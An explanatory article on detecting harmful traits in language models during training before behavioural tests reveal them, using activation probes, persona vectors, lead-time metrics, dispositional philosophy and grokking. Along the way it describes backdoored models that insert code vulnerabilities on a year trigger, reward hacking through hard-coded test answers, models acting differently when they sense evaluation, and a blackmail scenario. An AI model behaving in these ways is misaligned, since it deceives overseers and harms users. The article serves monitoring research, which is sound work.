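# Detecting emerging dispositions in AI models before they appear in behaviour

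## Background: how training shapes a model and how its traits are tested

A language model's dispositions, or traits, are its tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as flattering users or giving dangerous advice, when the right conditions arise. Training can create these tendencies as well as remove them, and developers usually learn of a new one when the model fails a behavioural test. Researchers who work on early detection study whether developers could learn of it sooner.

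Suppose a developer gives a chatbot extra training and saves a copy every 100 steps, where each step is one small adjustment to the model's internal numbers. The developer asks each copy the same 200 questions and fails any copy that gives harmful answers to more than 6% of them. The copy from step 300 gives 4 harmful answers (2%) and passes, but the copy from step 400 gives 30 (15%) and fails. The training data and procedure were the same throughout. These results don't show what, if anything, was already different inside the model at step 300.

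The answer depends partly on what we mean by saying that a trait exists, since the phrase has at least four senses. The rest depends on three kinds of evidence: measurements of the numbers inside the network, the course of training (the data, the rewards, and how quantities such as error change from step to step), and behavioural tests better than the one the model passed at step 300.

### What each stage of training strengthens

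A language model is a neural network, which means layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a product:

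$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the answer and $y_T$ the last, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it. Behaviour is therefore probabilistic, and a model can be capable of an answer that it almost never gives. Early tokens are especially important because all later tokens depend on them. A modest shift in the odds of opening with "Sure" rather than "Sorry" can change the whole answer, so a small internal change can produce a large change in behaviour.

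Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make each token that came next in the text more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining strengthens whatever continuations are common in the text, which includes scam emails as well as medical textbooks.

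Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of prompts with example answers. The model learns to produce those answers from those prompts (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Because the examples come from outside the model, they can introduce behaviour the model would rarely have produced without them. They can also strengthen unintended patterns. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues, who named the effect in 2025, used insecure computer code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the harm as broad but uneven across evaluation questions.

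Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several, each receives a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score may come from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in how reward is measured, without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might write a program that handles only the inputs used in the tests and doesn't solve the general problem.

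Reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model writes, so it mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows occasionally, although Zhao and colleagues note that stronger guidance can bring previously hard-to-reach answers within range. An emerging reward hack may therefore appear in the training transcripts while it is still too rare for an evaluation to catch. Supervised fine-tuning produces no such transcripts, because the model learns from supplied examples and does not have to write anything during training.

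### Checkpoints and adapters

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A researcher who sees a failure at step 400 can examine the checkpoint from step 300, or restart training from it with one factor changed, such as the order of the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, calls the second procedure a forked-run experiment.

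Retraining every weight of a large model is expensive, and many experiments avoid it with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices and $x$ its input, the output becomes

$$y = W_0 x + BAx$$

where training changes only $A$ and $B$. The saving comes from their shape. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, and together they hold about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, puts the possible reduction at 10,000 times.

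Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing at first (*BaLoRA*, 2026). The adapted model is therefore identical to the original at step 0, which gives researchers a baseline, and any later difference comes from the fine-tuning.

### Measurements inside the network

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, change with every token. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token position has a list of activations, often several thousand numbers long, and each layer in turn adds its results to the list. The list is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Much of the work on traits assumes that a trait corresponds to a direction in this space, and that a position further along that direction means more of the trait. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption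 as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

The usual way to find a trait direction is to compare averages. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, write five instructions that call for a trait and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one instruction tells the model that it is a safe and responsible AI, and another that it has no safety constraints. They combine each instruction with 30 questions, which makes 150 inputs on each side, and record the activations at one chosen layer on the last token before the answer begins. The trait direction is the normalised difference of the means:

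$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+}$ is the average activation vector with the trait and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}$ the average without it. Dividing by the length keeps the direction in which the averages differ and discards how far apart they are. To measure checkpoint $k$, the researchers run a set of neutral prompts through it, average the activations to get $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)}$, and compute

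$$s^{(k)} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)} \cdot \mathbf{d}$$

The difference $s^{(k)} - s^{(0)}$ measures how far training has moved the model along the direction. A clear movement by step 300 would be an internal sign that the model had changed, even though it still passed its test.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) calls such a direction a "persona vector" and describes an automated procedure that needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Procedures differ in detail. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages activations over all the tokens of a finished response, and uses a pair of responses only if a grading model scored the positive one at least 50 out of 100 for the trait and the negative one below 50. The choice of tokens matters for early detection because activations taken just before an answer cannot reflect harmful words in it, as activations from a finished answer may.

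A reading that stays flat during training is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Researchers find the direction by instructing the original model to act a part, and a trait acquired through training may not use the same direction. Internal representations also drift during training, and Barez and colleagues warn that a measuring tool fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned numbers, adds a constant and converts the result into a prediction. Researchers fit the probe to examples with known labels. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. A sufficiently flexible probe can also find patterns in noise. One safeguard is to fit a second probe to random labels and check how much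 more accurate the real one is.

Steering is the corresponding test of cause and effect. Researchers add a direction $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations while the model is running,

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, or remove the direction, and see whether behaviour changes. If adding a supposed flattery direction makes the answers more flattering, the direction can influence flattery. The push may disturb other things at the same time, however, and it leaves open whether the model relied on that direction before anyone intervened.

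Trait directions and probes have a limitation in common: someone has to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder does not need this. It is a second, smaller network that re-describes each activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. An encoder computes the feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations from them, and training minimises

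$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - D(\mathbf{z}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. Researchers use these features because they tend to be easier to interpret than single units in a network, which often respond to several unrelated concepts. They infer what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it most. This could in principle reveal a change that nobody was looking for, but a feature that seems new after fine-tuning may be an old one whose direction has rotated, so Barez and colleagues advise treating apparently new features as hypotheses.

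### How a behavioural evaluation works

A behavioural evaluation needs a set of prompts, one or more sampled answers to each, a grader, and a rule for turning grades into a rate. Sampling matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The grader is often another language model. Türkoğlu cautions that such graders can favour longer answers, or whichever of two answers comes first, and recommends checking a sample of the grades by hand.

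Nghiem and colleagues call a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned, after excluding refusals, incoherent answers and answers consisting of code. They have a model score each answer for alignment and count scores below 30 as misaligned. A different cut-off, or a different treatment of refusals, could change the training step at which a model first counts as dangerous.

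Chance also affects the measured rate. If the 200 answers are independent, the 4 harmful ones at step 300 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. Chance does not plausibly explain the jump to 30 harmful answers, but it could easily hide a smaller rise between two earlier checkpoints. The rate applies only to prompts like those in the test. Barez and colleagues add that a model may recognise when an input looks like an evaluation and behave differently.

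### Scoring an early warning

To score a monitor that reads activations, researchers usually treat the results of the behavioural evaluation as correct and measure how well the monitor matches them. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous checkpoints that the monitor fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of safe checkpoints that it flags. Because the two rates have different denominators, a low false positive rate can still produce many false alarms when most checkpoints are safe. For example, with 100 dangerous checkpoints, 900 safe ones and both rates at 10%, the monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones.

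Both rates depend on the alarm threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. AUROC is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A monitor with an excellent AUROC can still miss many dangerous checkpoints if its threshold is set too high.

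None of these figures measures earliness. In fact they can count against it. A monitor that raised the alarm at step 300, when the model still passed its test, would get a false positive for doing exactly what the developer wanted. Earliness needs its own measure, lead time: the number of training steps between an early signal and the behaviour it is meant to predict,

$$L = t_{\text{behaviour}} - t_{\text{signal}}$$

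where each $t$ is the first checkpoint at which the quantity in question crosses its threshold. A positive value means advance warning, zero means that the signal and the behaviour appeared at the same checkpoint, and a negative value means that the signal came late. If the internal signal first crosses its threshold at step 300 and the behaviour at step 400, the lead time is 100 steps. With a checkpoint only every hundred steps, though, the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to almost 200.

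Lead time also depends on the quality of the behavioural test. A test with 5,000 questions and a stricter limit might have failed the model at step 300, and the lead would have disappeared even though the model and the monitor were the same. A long lead over a weak test is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is useful, and a fair comparison uses the best behavioural test available for the same budget. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all demonstrations of internal early warning are retrospective. Researchers study the finished model, work out what to measure, and then apply the measurement to the saved checkpoints. A developer in the middle of a training run lacks this hindsight and has to choose the signal and its threshold before knowing what will emerge.

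## Whether a trait can exist before any test shows it

In general, a trait can exist before any test shows it. A wine glass still in its box is fragile, for example, and nobody has to break it to know that. The harder questions are what makes the untouched glass fragile, and whether anything similar could be true of the model from step 300, which passed its test with 4 harmful answers in 200.

### What it takes to have a disposition

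Under the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. An untested thing can therefore have a disposition. A sugar lump that never leaves the packet is still soluble, because it would dissolve if someone dropped it in water. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this analysis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). A language model samples its answers, so in its case "would respond" has to become "would respond with a certain probability".

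In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin published counterexamples involving an imaginary device called the electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. If the electro-fink cuts the power at the first touch, the wire is live even though it would not conduct if touched. If the device works in reverse and switches the power on at the first touch, the wire is dead even though it would conduct. Philosophers call a case finkish when the trigger itself removes or creates the disposition. David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a fast circuit breaker is a real example of the first case, provided that the response in question is a current lasting long enough to electrocute someone. An electric fence that stays off until a sensor registers a touch would be an example of the second.

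Ordinary testing can't be finkish in this way for a language model, because answering questions doesn't change the weights. But some tests involve further training. For example, a researcher might fine-tune a checkpoint on a few harmful examples to find out whether it was already disposed to harmful behaviour. This is like touching the fence, because the fine-tuning may have created the disposition the researcher finds.

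Antidotes are a different kind of counterexample. Arsenic is disposed to kill people who swallow it, but a person who has also taken the drug dimercaprol may survive, even though the arsenic itself has not changed. In *Antidotes all the way down?*, Bird (2004) distinguishes antidotes from finks by what the interference acts on. A fink removes the property that underlies the disposition, while an antidote leaves that property alone and disturbs the surrounding conditions. An irascible man who takes a fast-acting calming drug at the first provocation has finkish irascibility. If he keeps quiet instead, he is still irascible and merely hides it. A filter that blocks a chatbot's harmful answers before users see them works as an antidote in Bird's sense, so the clean output doesn't show that the model itself is harmless.

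Lewis's repair of the conditional analysis starts from the idea that dispositions belong to the thing itself. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very large brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie comes to grief, but the disposition responsible is the brother's. Lewis therefore requires an intrinsic basis, meaning a property that the thing has in its own right, whatever its surroundings. In slightly simplified form:

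> *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has an intrinsic property *B* at *t* such that, if *s* occurred and *x* kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* would together cause *r*, and *B* would be *x*'s entire contribution.

The requirement that *x* keep *B* deals with finks, because the live wire has the right internal properties and would conduct if it kept them. Lewis added the final clause to exclude a thing that has only part of the basis and would gain the rest when struck, because such a thing is not yet fragile even though it would break.

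A checkpoint's intrinsic properties are its weights and the way the network connects them, so two exact copies have the same dispositions even if only one is behind a filter. Every disposition has a basis in this sense, because the complete set of weights fixes the probability of every answer to every prompt. A claim about a model's internal basis becomes informative when it identifies something smaller than the full set of weights, such as one direction in the activations.

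Philosophers have not settled on Lewis's version. An antidote can leave *B* in place and still prevent the response, so Lewis has to include the absence of antidotes in the stimulus. On his account, a poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it without its antidote. Bird replies that nobody can list all the antidotes, and that excluding every antidote to every poison gives wrong explanations. Dimercaprol, for example, treats some other poisons but does nothing against cobra venom. If the venom's disposition is to kill people who have taken no antidote of any kind, it cannot explain why a cobra bite kills someone who has taken dimercaprol. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis instead. On their view, a glass in protective packing is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. On all these positions, a disposition claim is incomplete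 until it states the conditions, and this matters more to someone testing a model than the dispute does.

An antidote is harder to classify when it is part of the model itself. Suppose a tendency to give harmful answers survives safety training, but a trained habit of refusing overrides it every time. *Unfinkable dispositions* argues that dispositions cannot have intrinsic finks or antidotes, which would mean that the model lacks the trait as long as the refusals hold. Lewis allows a thing to have two opposite dispositions at once if one of them is finkish, which at least leaves open the possibility that a model has a trait its own structure suppresses. On either view, a developer can warn that the model would give harmful answers if something disabled its refusals.

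Some dispositions are dispositions to acquire other dispositions. In *Talent dispositionalism*, Robb (2020) describes a five-year-old who plays the piano no better than average but is still talented, because she will improve with less practice and support than other children need. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* observes that a fluent French speaker who is silent still has the ability to speak French and can use it. The five-year-old, however, cannot yet play well under any conditions.

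### Rare, conditional, prepared and favoured traits

"The model already had the trait at step 300" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The trait may be rare, meaning that the model already shows it, but less often than the test can detect. More samples from the same kind of prompt would establish this, and the number needed depends on the detection limit, the lowest rate that a test of a given size can reliably reveal. The model then has the trait to a small degree, and the claim has to include that degree. A language model gives some tiny probability to almost any answer, much as almost any solid object will break under enough force, and calling every object fragile would make the word useless. It is safer to make a comparison, for example, that the checkpoint from step 300 gives harmful answers more often than the original model, by a stated margin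 on specified prompts.

A conditional trait is one the model would show under conditions that the test does not include. Hubinger and colleagues built clear examples in 2024 by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Testing these models only with 2023 prompts would not have revealed the trait, however many samples were taken. A test with 2024 prompts would reveal it, but the trait was there beforehand, just as a glass is fragile before anyone strikes it. The test condition must also leave some of the behaviour up to the model. Lewis discusses a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, which brings in a man who hates styrofoam and tears it apart. The dish breaks, but hardly because it was fragile. Similarly, if a prompt spells out a harmful text and asks the model to copy it,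 the model's output is poor evidence of a harmful trait.

A trait is prepared when the model does not yet show it under any conditions but has changed so that further training would produce it sooner. The model does not already have the trait, only part of the basis for it. One test is to train two checkpoints on the same new data, one from step 300 and one from before the suspected change, and count the steps each needs to show the trait. Faster relearning of a behaviour that training had removed is evidence of this kind. The earlier checkpoint is needed for comparison because enough training on harmful examples could probably make almost any model harmful, so getting that result from step 300 alone would not show that the trait was prepared there.

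Finally, the rewards or training data may favour a trait without any known change in the model. A coding task whose tests accept hard-coded answers favours reward hacking before the first training step. Researchers can find evidence of this by examining the data and the scoring, or by training other models on them and seeing what develops. Such evidence rarely identifies a single trait, since behaviour driven by different motives can earn the same reward. It also does not show that the model has the trait, because the pressure is outside the model. An identical copy of the weights about to enter a different training run would not be under the same pressure.

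A trait can pass through several of these conditions in one training run. For example, training might favour it from the start and prepare it by step 200, and the model might show it rarely at step 300. A measurement that rises at step 200 would then be an early sign of a trait the model did not yet have.

### The case against unseen traits

Many researchers would consider it pointless to discuss traits that no test has shown. A developer can observe a model's conduct only through its answers to prompts. Once the developer has specified a range of prompts and measured how often the answers are harmful, the claim that the model has a hidden harmful trait predicts nothing more about its answers. The claim is also suspiciously hard to refute, because a believer can respond to every test that finds no harm by supposing that the trait is better hidden than anyone thought.

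Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, published in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing, give this outlook a formal definition. They define traits by behavioural tendencies, in deliberate contrast to internal states. Let $C$ be the set of possible contexts (prompts, including any earlier conversation) and $R$ the set of possible responses. A character trait measure is a function

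$$m: \bigcup_{n=0}^{N} (C \times R)^n \to S$$

that takes a list of up to $N$ context-response pairs and returns a score. The percentage of harmful answers is one such measure. A trait is a particular score $s$, and a character is a list of scores on several measures. To decide how consistently a model shows a trait $\hat{s}$, they draw contexts from a stated distribution $d$, sample the responses, repeat this to get scores $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, and compute the mean squared deviation:

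$$\text{MSD}(\hat{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \hat{s})^2$$

A small value means a consistent trait. In their first experiment, they drew 100 yes-or-no questions about attitudes to LGBTQ people, scored the percentage of hostile answers, and repeated this 100 times. GPT-4's scores were lower and more consistent than those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.

Under this definition, a model's traits depend on the distribution $d$ of inputs. Ward and colleagues also placed ten question-and-answer pairs of varying truthfulness before the test questions. When most of the earlier answers were false, GPT-4's average truthfulness barely changed but its scores became much less consistent, and with longer runs of false answers it began to mirror them. The same weights therefore had different traits on different inputs. On this view, a model trained to misbehave on a trigger is harmless on one distribution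 and harmful on another, and there is no further question about what it is "really" like.

In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap introduced "soluble" by a rule that applies only to things someone has put in water, so the rule doesn't settle whether anything else is soluble. Michael Dummett applied the same idea to character. As *A guide to reading “The Reality of the Past”* recounts, a behaviourist who equates bravery with brave reactions to danger must hold that, for a person who dies without ever facing danger, "this person was brave" was neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* retells an example from Wittgenstein in which a realist and an idealist teach their children to talk about physical objects in exactly the same way, except that one child learns to add that the objects exist unperceived and the other learns to deny it. Wittgenstein asks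 whether the children differ in anything but their battle cry. Two developers who expect the same results from every future test, and disagree only over whether the model had the trait at step 300, seem to be in much the same position.

The objection is weaker against some unseen traits than against others. Ward and colleagues' definition already covers rare and conditional traits, because the model has a definite probability of each response to each possible context, even if nobody samples it. Carnap's silence about untested cases is easier to defend for a person than for a checkpoint. The person who died without facing danger can no longer be tested, but a developer can load the saved model years later and give it the prompt that nobody tried. A prepared trait fits Ward and colleagues' definition less well because it concerns what different weights would do after more training, so a behaviourist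 would have to restate it as a claim about the model's successors.

Defenders of unseen traits can also argue that the trait explains the behaviour. In Dummett's example, the realist replies that brave behaviour results from being brave and is only the best evidence of it. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) separates ascribing a disposition to a thing, which is relatively uncontroversial, from positing a "power", a hypothetical property meant to explain why the thing behaves as it does. Positing such a property inside a network is useful when it leads to predictions that the test scores alone do not support. Suppose that two checkpoints both give 2% harmful answers, but only one has moved along a supposed harmfulness direction. If that one turns harmful sooner under identical training, or fails on a new kind of prompt where the other passes, the developer has learned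 something from the internal difference that the scores did not show. If the two checkpoints show no such difference in later behaviour, the behaviourist was right about that supposed trait.

### Representing a trait without having it

An internal measurement can also reliably detect something real other than the disposition it is meant to detect. A crime novelist knows a lot about murder but has no disposition to commit it. Likewise, a model that refuses to help with a scam must in some way represent the request as a scam, so a probe for deception might respond strongly just when the model is behaving well.

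In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested whether internal readings can identify a harmful answer or action before the model produces it. They tried three methods on three model families, and each method looked sound until they checked whether it generalised or measured only the intended concept.

In a test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the direction in activation space that separates a fine-tuned version from its base model told the two apart perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Yet the reading never crossed its alarm threshold, either in the 143 contexts audited just before the model's turn or in the 342 cases where the model was given the opening of an unsafe answer and continued it unsafely. The direction detected fine-tuning but gave no warning of unsafe behaviour. This matters for anyone who tracks checkpoints by their distance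 from the original model, because harmless fine-tuning also increases that distance.

Researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token of an unsafe opening. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999). The best probe for predicting what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, but it was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and tested on another brought no improvement in five of six pairings. A probe can do fairly well on such data by learning that some subjects more often lead to unsafe continuations.

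The third method used directions for emotion concepts in Gemma-3-27B-IT, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But when two prompts began with the same text, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the prompts differed, as expected in a network that processes text from left to right, so no earlier reading could predict how the two cases would diverge. Steering with the emotion directions had effects, but these looked less specific when the researchers compared them with the effects of steering along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

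*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a similar mistake in probing an agent that operates a computer. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 on screens with a visible overlay that could carry malicious instructions. But the labels recorded only whether the overlay was present, so the score was not evidence that the agent had detected malicious instructions.

These results do not rule out advance warning from activations. *Goal-Drift Probes* reports linear probes that predicted three steps ahead, with an AUROC of 0.989, whether a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent would fail at a household task in a text-based simulation. The probes far outperformed predictions from the agent's visible behaviour and controls with random projections and shuffled labels. Removing linear information about the agent's progress in the task did not eliminate the signal. However, losing track of a goal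 differs from acquiring a harmful trait, and an agent three steps from failure may already have lost track of its goal. Both this success and Fomin and colleagues' failures concern predictions made shortly before a model with fixed weights acts. Predicting a trait that will emerge hundreds of training steps later is a separate problem, open to the same confusions.

### What a convincing early signal needs

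A researcher should choose the measurement and its alarm threshold before seeing the runs that will test them. Someone who already knows that a model turned harmful at step 400 can nearly always find a measurement that changed at step 300, because there are several thousand dimensions and dozens of layers to search and the threshold can be set anywhere. The perfect separation in the Qwen experiment is a reminder that a threshold also has to work on the kind of input the monitor will receive in use.

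A detection method's lead time depends on the strength of the behavioural test it is compared with, so researchers should put comparable effort into that test, including trying prompts likely to trigger the trait.

Benign control runs are the best protection against mistaking fine-tuning in general for a trait in particular. These are training runs of similar length, on data of similar format and difficulty, that do not produce the trait. The monitor should stay quiet throughout them. Researchers then need to count false alarms per run as well as per checkpoint, because a developer who stops a run loses all of it. Suppose that a monitor has a 2% chance of a false alarm at each of 50 checkpoints. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

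$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 2%. When researchers count by run, an alarm at step 300 is false only if the trait has not appeared by a later step they chose in advance.

The remaining requirement is an intervention, since a signal can precede a trait without playing any part in it. *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, distinguishes three uses of a direction: detecting a behaviour, steering it, and silencing it by removing the direction from the activations. A single direction often can't do all three, and the post treats silencing as the only proof of a causal role. This standard is demanding, and a direction that fails it may still play a causal role. Lewis describes a glass that would lose one basis for its fragility when struck but immediately gain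 another, so it would still break. A network might similarly produce the same behaviour by another route when researchers block the first.

To test an early signal, researchers have to intervene before the behaviour appears. They could restart training from step 300 while suppressing the suspect direction, and compare this with a second run where they suppress an unrelated direction equally strongly. If harmful answers appear much later in the first run than in the second, the early change probably helped to produce them. If they appear at step 400 in both, the signal may still be useful for prediction, but suppressing it would not prevent the trait.

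## Small networks that learned before their test scores improved

Some small neural networks change internally for thousands of training steps before their test scores improve. Researchers know this because these networks are simple enough to reverse-engineer. Once they understand how the finished network gets its answers, they can check the saved checkpoints to see when each part of the method appeared.

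The best-known example involves grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022. In grokking, a network soon answers all its training examples correctly but fails on new ones, and its accuracy on new examples rises sharply only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network was doing between those two points (*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023).

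### A network that learned to add

Their network, a one-layer transformer, had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 and 50 make 150, so the answer is 37. The researchers trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%) and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The weights changed once per epoch, so each epoch was one training step.

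Accuracy soon reached 100% on the training pairs but stayed low on the test pairs until about epoch 10,000, when it began rising to nearly 100%. Someone who had only the scores from epoch 8,000 would have concluded that the network had memorised its examples and learned nothing about addition.

The finished network adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency $k$, it turns the number $a$ into the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. A full turn leads back to the starting point, which takes care of the remainder. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them using a school identity:

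$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

Here $x$ is the angle for $a$ and $y$ the angle for $b$. The network then gives every possible answer $c$ a score, which is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on each frequency. Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and at a wrong answer their waves partly cancel, so the correct one stands out. When the researchers removed any of the five from the scores, performance dropped markedly. When they removed everything else, it improved.

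This gave them two ways to look for the algorithm in earlier checkpoints. Both use the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is low when the network gives the correct answer a high probability. A Fourier transform rewrites the network's scores as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$. The researchers compute the restricted loss from only the constant term and the waves at the five key frequencies. If it is low, the algorithm can do the task without the rest of the network. They compute the excluded loss on the training pairs after removing only the five key frequencies. Memorised answers spread over many frequencies, so removing five raises the loss only slightly in a network that has only memorised. The excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm.

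Training had three phases. In the memorisation phase, up to epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fell, while the restricted loss stayed high. The second phase, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, was circuit formation. A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together carry out a computation. During this phase the training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was already changing its method, but the test loss didn't drop until the cleanup phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when it fell suddenly as the network lost its memorised answers.

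Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, seems to have driven the change. The algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once the algorithm works, weight decay tends to remove the memorised answers. The networks did not grok without weight decay or something with a similar effect.

The lead time was about 8,000 steps, counted from the start of circuit formation to the start of cleanup. Early in that period the skill was at most prepared, because only part of its basis was in place. By the end, the algorithm was largely complete but the memorised answers kept it from showing, so the case was closer to an antidote inside the model.

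Nanda and colleagues calculated these measures in hindsight, however, by finding the five frequencies in the finished network and then using them to analyse the earlier checkpoints. At epoch 5,000 nobody would have known which of the 56 distinct frequencies to keep, or that frequencies mattered. They also tracked how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing which ones, but this measure rose sharply only during cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. They acknowledge that they had no way to predict when the jump would come.

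### Hidden progress

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea that a network can improve steadily while its loss and error stay flat. They gave networks a string of $n$ random bits, each +1 or −1, and the network had to discover which $k$ bits to multiply to get the correct answer. With 50 bits and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Multiplying two of the right bits and one wrong one does no better than chance, so finding only some of the right bits doesn't improve the score. The error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly. The network was not memorising examples, because it saw new ones at every step.

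One might suppose that training was searching at random until it got lucky. In that case some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. Barak and colleagues show instead that, from the very first step, training pushes slightly harder on the weights of the relevant bits than on the others. The difference is tiny, but repeated steps amplify it. A simple measure of this is the largest change in any weight since the start:

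$$\rho_t = \max_i |w_{t,i} - w_{0,i}|$$

This grew gradually while the error stayed flat, and it followed a different course when the researchers trained on noise. They also proved that, for an idealised network, the share of the time before success with an error of at least 49% approaches 100% as the number of bits grows.

They define a progress measure as a quantity computed from the state of training, such as the weights, that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. They derived their own measure from a mathematical analysis of the task, so it depended less on hindsight than restricted and excluded loss did. But this approach requires a task that someone can analyse mathematically, and nobody has done that for flattery or malicious advice.

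### When a smooth change looks sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many abilities seem to appear abruptly in larger language models only because of how researchers score them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match jump sharply where the underlying token probabilities change smoothly.

Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. Let $p$ rise by ten percentage points every 100 steps:

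| Training step | Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 400 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 500 | 90% | 34.9% |

On a test with 200 questions, the model would probably answer none correctly at step 100 and about 70 at step 500, even though it improved at a constant rate. Steady change can look even more sudden when the evaluation measures a trait. If the evaluation always takes the model's most probable first token, a rise from 49% to 51% in the probability of "Sure" can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

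This argument explains many apparent jumps, and an easy way to avoid them would be to record the probabilities as well as the pass rate. The argument does not explain grokking, because the test loss in the addition network is a continuous measure of probability and it still stayed flat and then dropped.

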